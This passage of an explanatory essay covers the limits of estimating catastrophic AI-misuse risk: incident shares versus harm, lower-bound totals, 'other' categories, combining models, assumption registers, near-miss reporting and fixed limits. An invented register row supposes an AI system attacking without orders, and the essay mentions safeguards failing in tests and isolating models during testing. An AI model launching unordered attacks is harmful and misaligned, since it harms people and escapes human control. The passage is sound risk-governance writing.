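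Even with perfect data, the result would be a share of *incidents*, which can be very different from a share of *harm*. Suppose the average known incident costs $1 million, and one incident in 10,000 is a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The catastrophes add $100 million to the expected cost of each incident, so they account for 99 per cent of the total. Yet a database of 200 incidents has a 98 per cent chance of containing no catastrophes. The possibility of a catastrophe adds only 0.01 percentage points to the true chance that the next incident is of an unseen type, which is too little to notice in an estimate of 15 per cent.

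The method is still useful for planning everyday work. A team that investigates AI fraud could use it to estimate how often it will meet something unfamiliar, and a falling rate would suggest that its categories are becoming more complete. But a government can't use it to find out whether the worst possible attack is on the list.

### When is a total only a lower limit?

Experts at the 2026 workshop suggested that the totals from current models are only lower limits on risk. If so, it matters how much the models leave out. Jackson and colleagues write that the field has no objective test of when a set of scenarios is large enough. Even cybersecurity, which has established classifications, has only partial coverage.

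A lower limit on expected deaths can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Suppose a government won't accept more than 10 expected deaths a year from an AI system. If the scenarios studied so far already add up to 12, the system fails the test, and finding more scenarios can't change that. If they add up to 4, the government still can't tell whether the system passes, because the missing scenarios could add 1 death or 100. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider such models suitable for finding important pathways or comparing safeguards, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough.

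However, an incomplete total is a lower limit on the real risk only if the estimates in it are not too high. Suppose the real risk is 100 deaths a year and the chosen scenarios account for 40 of them. If the experts overestimate each scenario threefold, the model's total is 120, which is above the real risk despite the omissions. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study found both cautious assumptions, which raise the estimate, and missing accidents, which lower it, and could not tell which had the larger effect.

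Adding up misuse scenarios can cause a second kind of overestimate. If the same criminal group appears in five scenarios but has time for only one, the sum counts its attacks five times. Before calling a total a lower limit, the analyst should check it for both kinds of overestimate.

### An "other" category and several models

Adding Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry to a ranking lowers each named scenario's share of the total. In the invented list of five scenarios, C contributes 10 of the 27.5 expected deaths a year, or 36 per cent. If the analyst adds 20 deaths a year for "other", C's share falls to 21 per cent. The five named scenarios stay in the same order, but nobody can still claim that they cover all of the risk.

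The size of an "other" entry is largely guesswork, for the same reason as the figure for a flawed analysis. The entry also has no steps, so an analyst can't use it to find the weakest point in an attack or to test a particular safeguard. But it strengthens the case for measures that help in almost any disaster, such as spare hospital capacity or good backups. An analysis of named scenarios alone will underestimate the benefits of these measures.

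A second remedy is to build several models and compare them, which the workshop favoured over a single unified model. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Forecasters can check their predictions the next day, but there is no comparable record for catastrophic misuse, so analysts would again have to choose the weights by judgement.

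How the results are combined also matters, as it did for the control rods. Suppose three hypothetical models give estimates of $20 million, $100 million and $900 million for the yearly damage from an attack. The ordinary average is $340 million, and the geometric mean is about $122 million. Publishing all three estimates would be more honest than choosing either average, and the reasons the first and third models differ may be the most useful part of the exercise.

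Comparing models won't reveal a missing scenario if every team starts from the same incomplete inventory.

The workshop participants also discussed an international body that would compare independent models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. They noted that the panel needs governments to agree, which has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. AI developers would have strong commercial reasons to press such a body for low estimates.

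### Keeping track of assumptions

Models of AI misuse go out of date quickly, and it is easy to forget which assumptions a result depends on. Participants in the workshop wanted analysts to record each assumption with the evidence for it and their confidence in it. They generally agreed that new evidence should prompt an update, and that a fixed timetable alone is not enough. Part of such a register might look like this invented example:

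| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Event that should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices cannot complete the hardest step | A trial with recruited novices | Medium | A much more capable model, or a new trial |
| Attackers cannot get the best models | The developers' security tests | Medium | Theft of a model, or the release of an equally good open one |
| Only people start attacks | Past incidents | High | An attack by an AI system that nobody ordered |

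The Hugging Face breach would have prompted a review of the third assumption. A similar register at Los Alamos might have included the assumption that the absorbent in the drums could not burn. If it had, the switch to a wheat-based litter should have led someone to check the chemistry. Keeping a register seems to be the easiest of the remedies, and it would also have answered the complaint that nobody could follow the Reactor Safety Study's calculations. But a register contains only the assumptions analysts know they are making, and scenarios are often missed because of assumptions nobody thought to write down.

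### Reporting incidents and near misses

Better reporting would improve the inventory. The most valuable reports may be about failures that did no harm, such as the failed test of the German shutdown system. An AI developer could report that a safeguard stopped working during a test, or that a user almost obtained dangerous help. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so analysts can learn from them sooner.

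Companies have reason to keep such failures secret, because a report could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies had been reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. A neutral organisation could do the same for AI, publishing general lessons but sharing attack details only with people who need them.

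Reports from developers would still leave out attacks that nobody detected and attacks using models that people run on their own computers. A new reporting system can also create a false trend. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents every year, and organisations report 20 per cent of them before the system exists and 40 per cent afterwards. The number of reports doubles from 200 to 400 although the number of incidents hasn't changed. Analysts would need to estimate the reporting rate separately, for example by surveying a random sample of companies.

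### Fixed limits on unacceptable events

When analysts can't estimate a probability reliably, a government or developer can decide that some events must not happen and require strong protection against them whatever the estimate. International treaties, for example, ban biological and chemical weapons regardless of how likely anyone is to use them. Touzet and colleagues recommend combining guarantees against such events with probabilistic assessment of the remaining risks.

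This protects people from a mistaken probability, but somebody still has to think of the event to ban it. A limit also has to be precise enough to enforce. Jackson and colleagues criticize terms such as "meaningful uplift", which many thresholds for biological weapons use without saying how much uplift counts as meaningful. A strict limit can also prevent beneficial uses. A developer could ensure that its model never helped anyone build a biological weapon by blocking every question about biology, but this would also sacrifice whatever the model could contribute to medicine.

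When the inventory is incomplete, limits work best at a point that many scenarios have to pass through. Filtering all the exhaust air from an underground repository protects people outside no matter which drum bursts or what it contains. Isolating an AI model from outside networks during testing would also block many attacks, including some that nobody has listed. This protection depends on the isolation working, so the developer would have to test the isolation as thoroughly as it tests the model.
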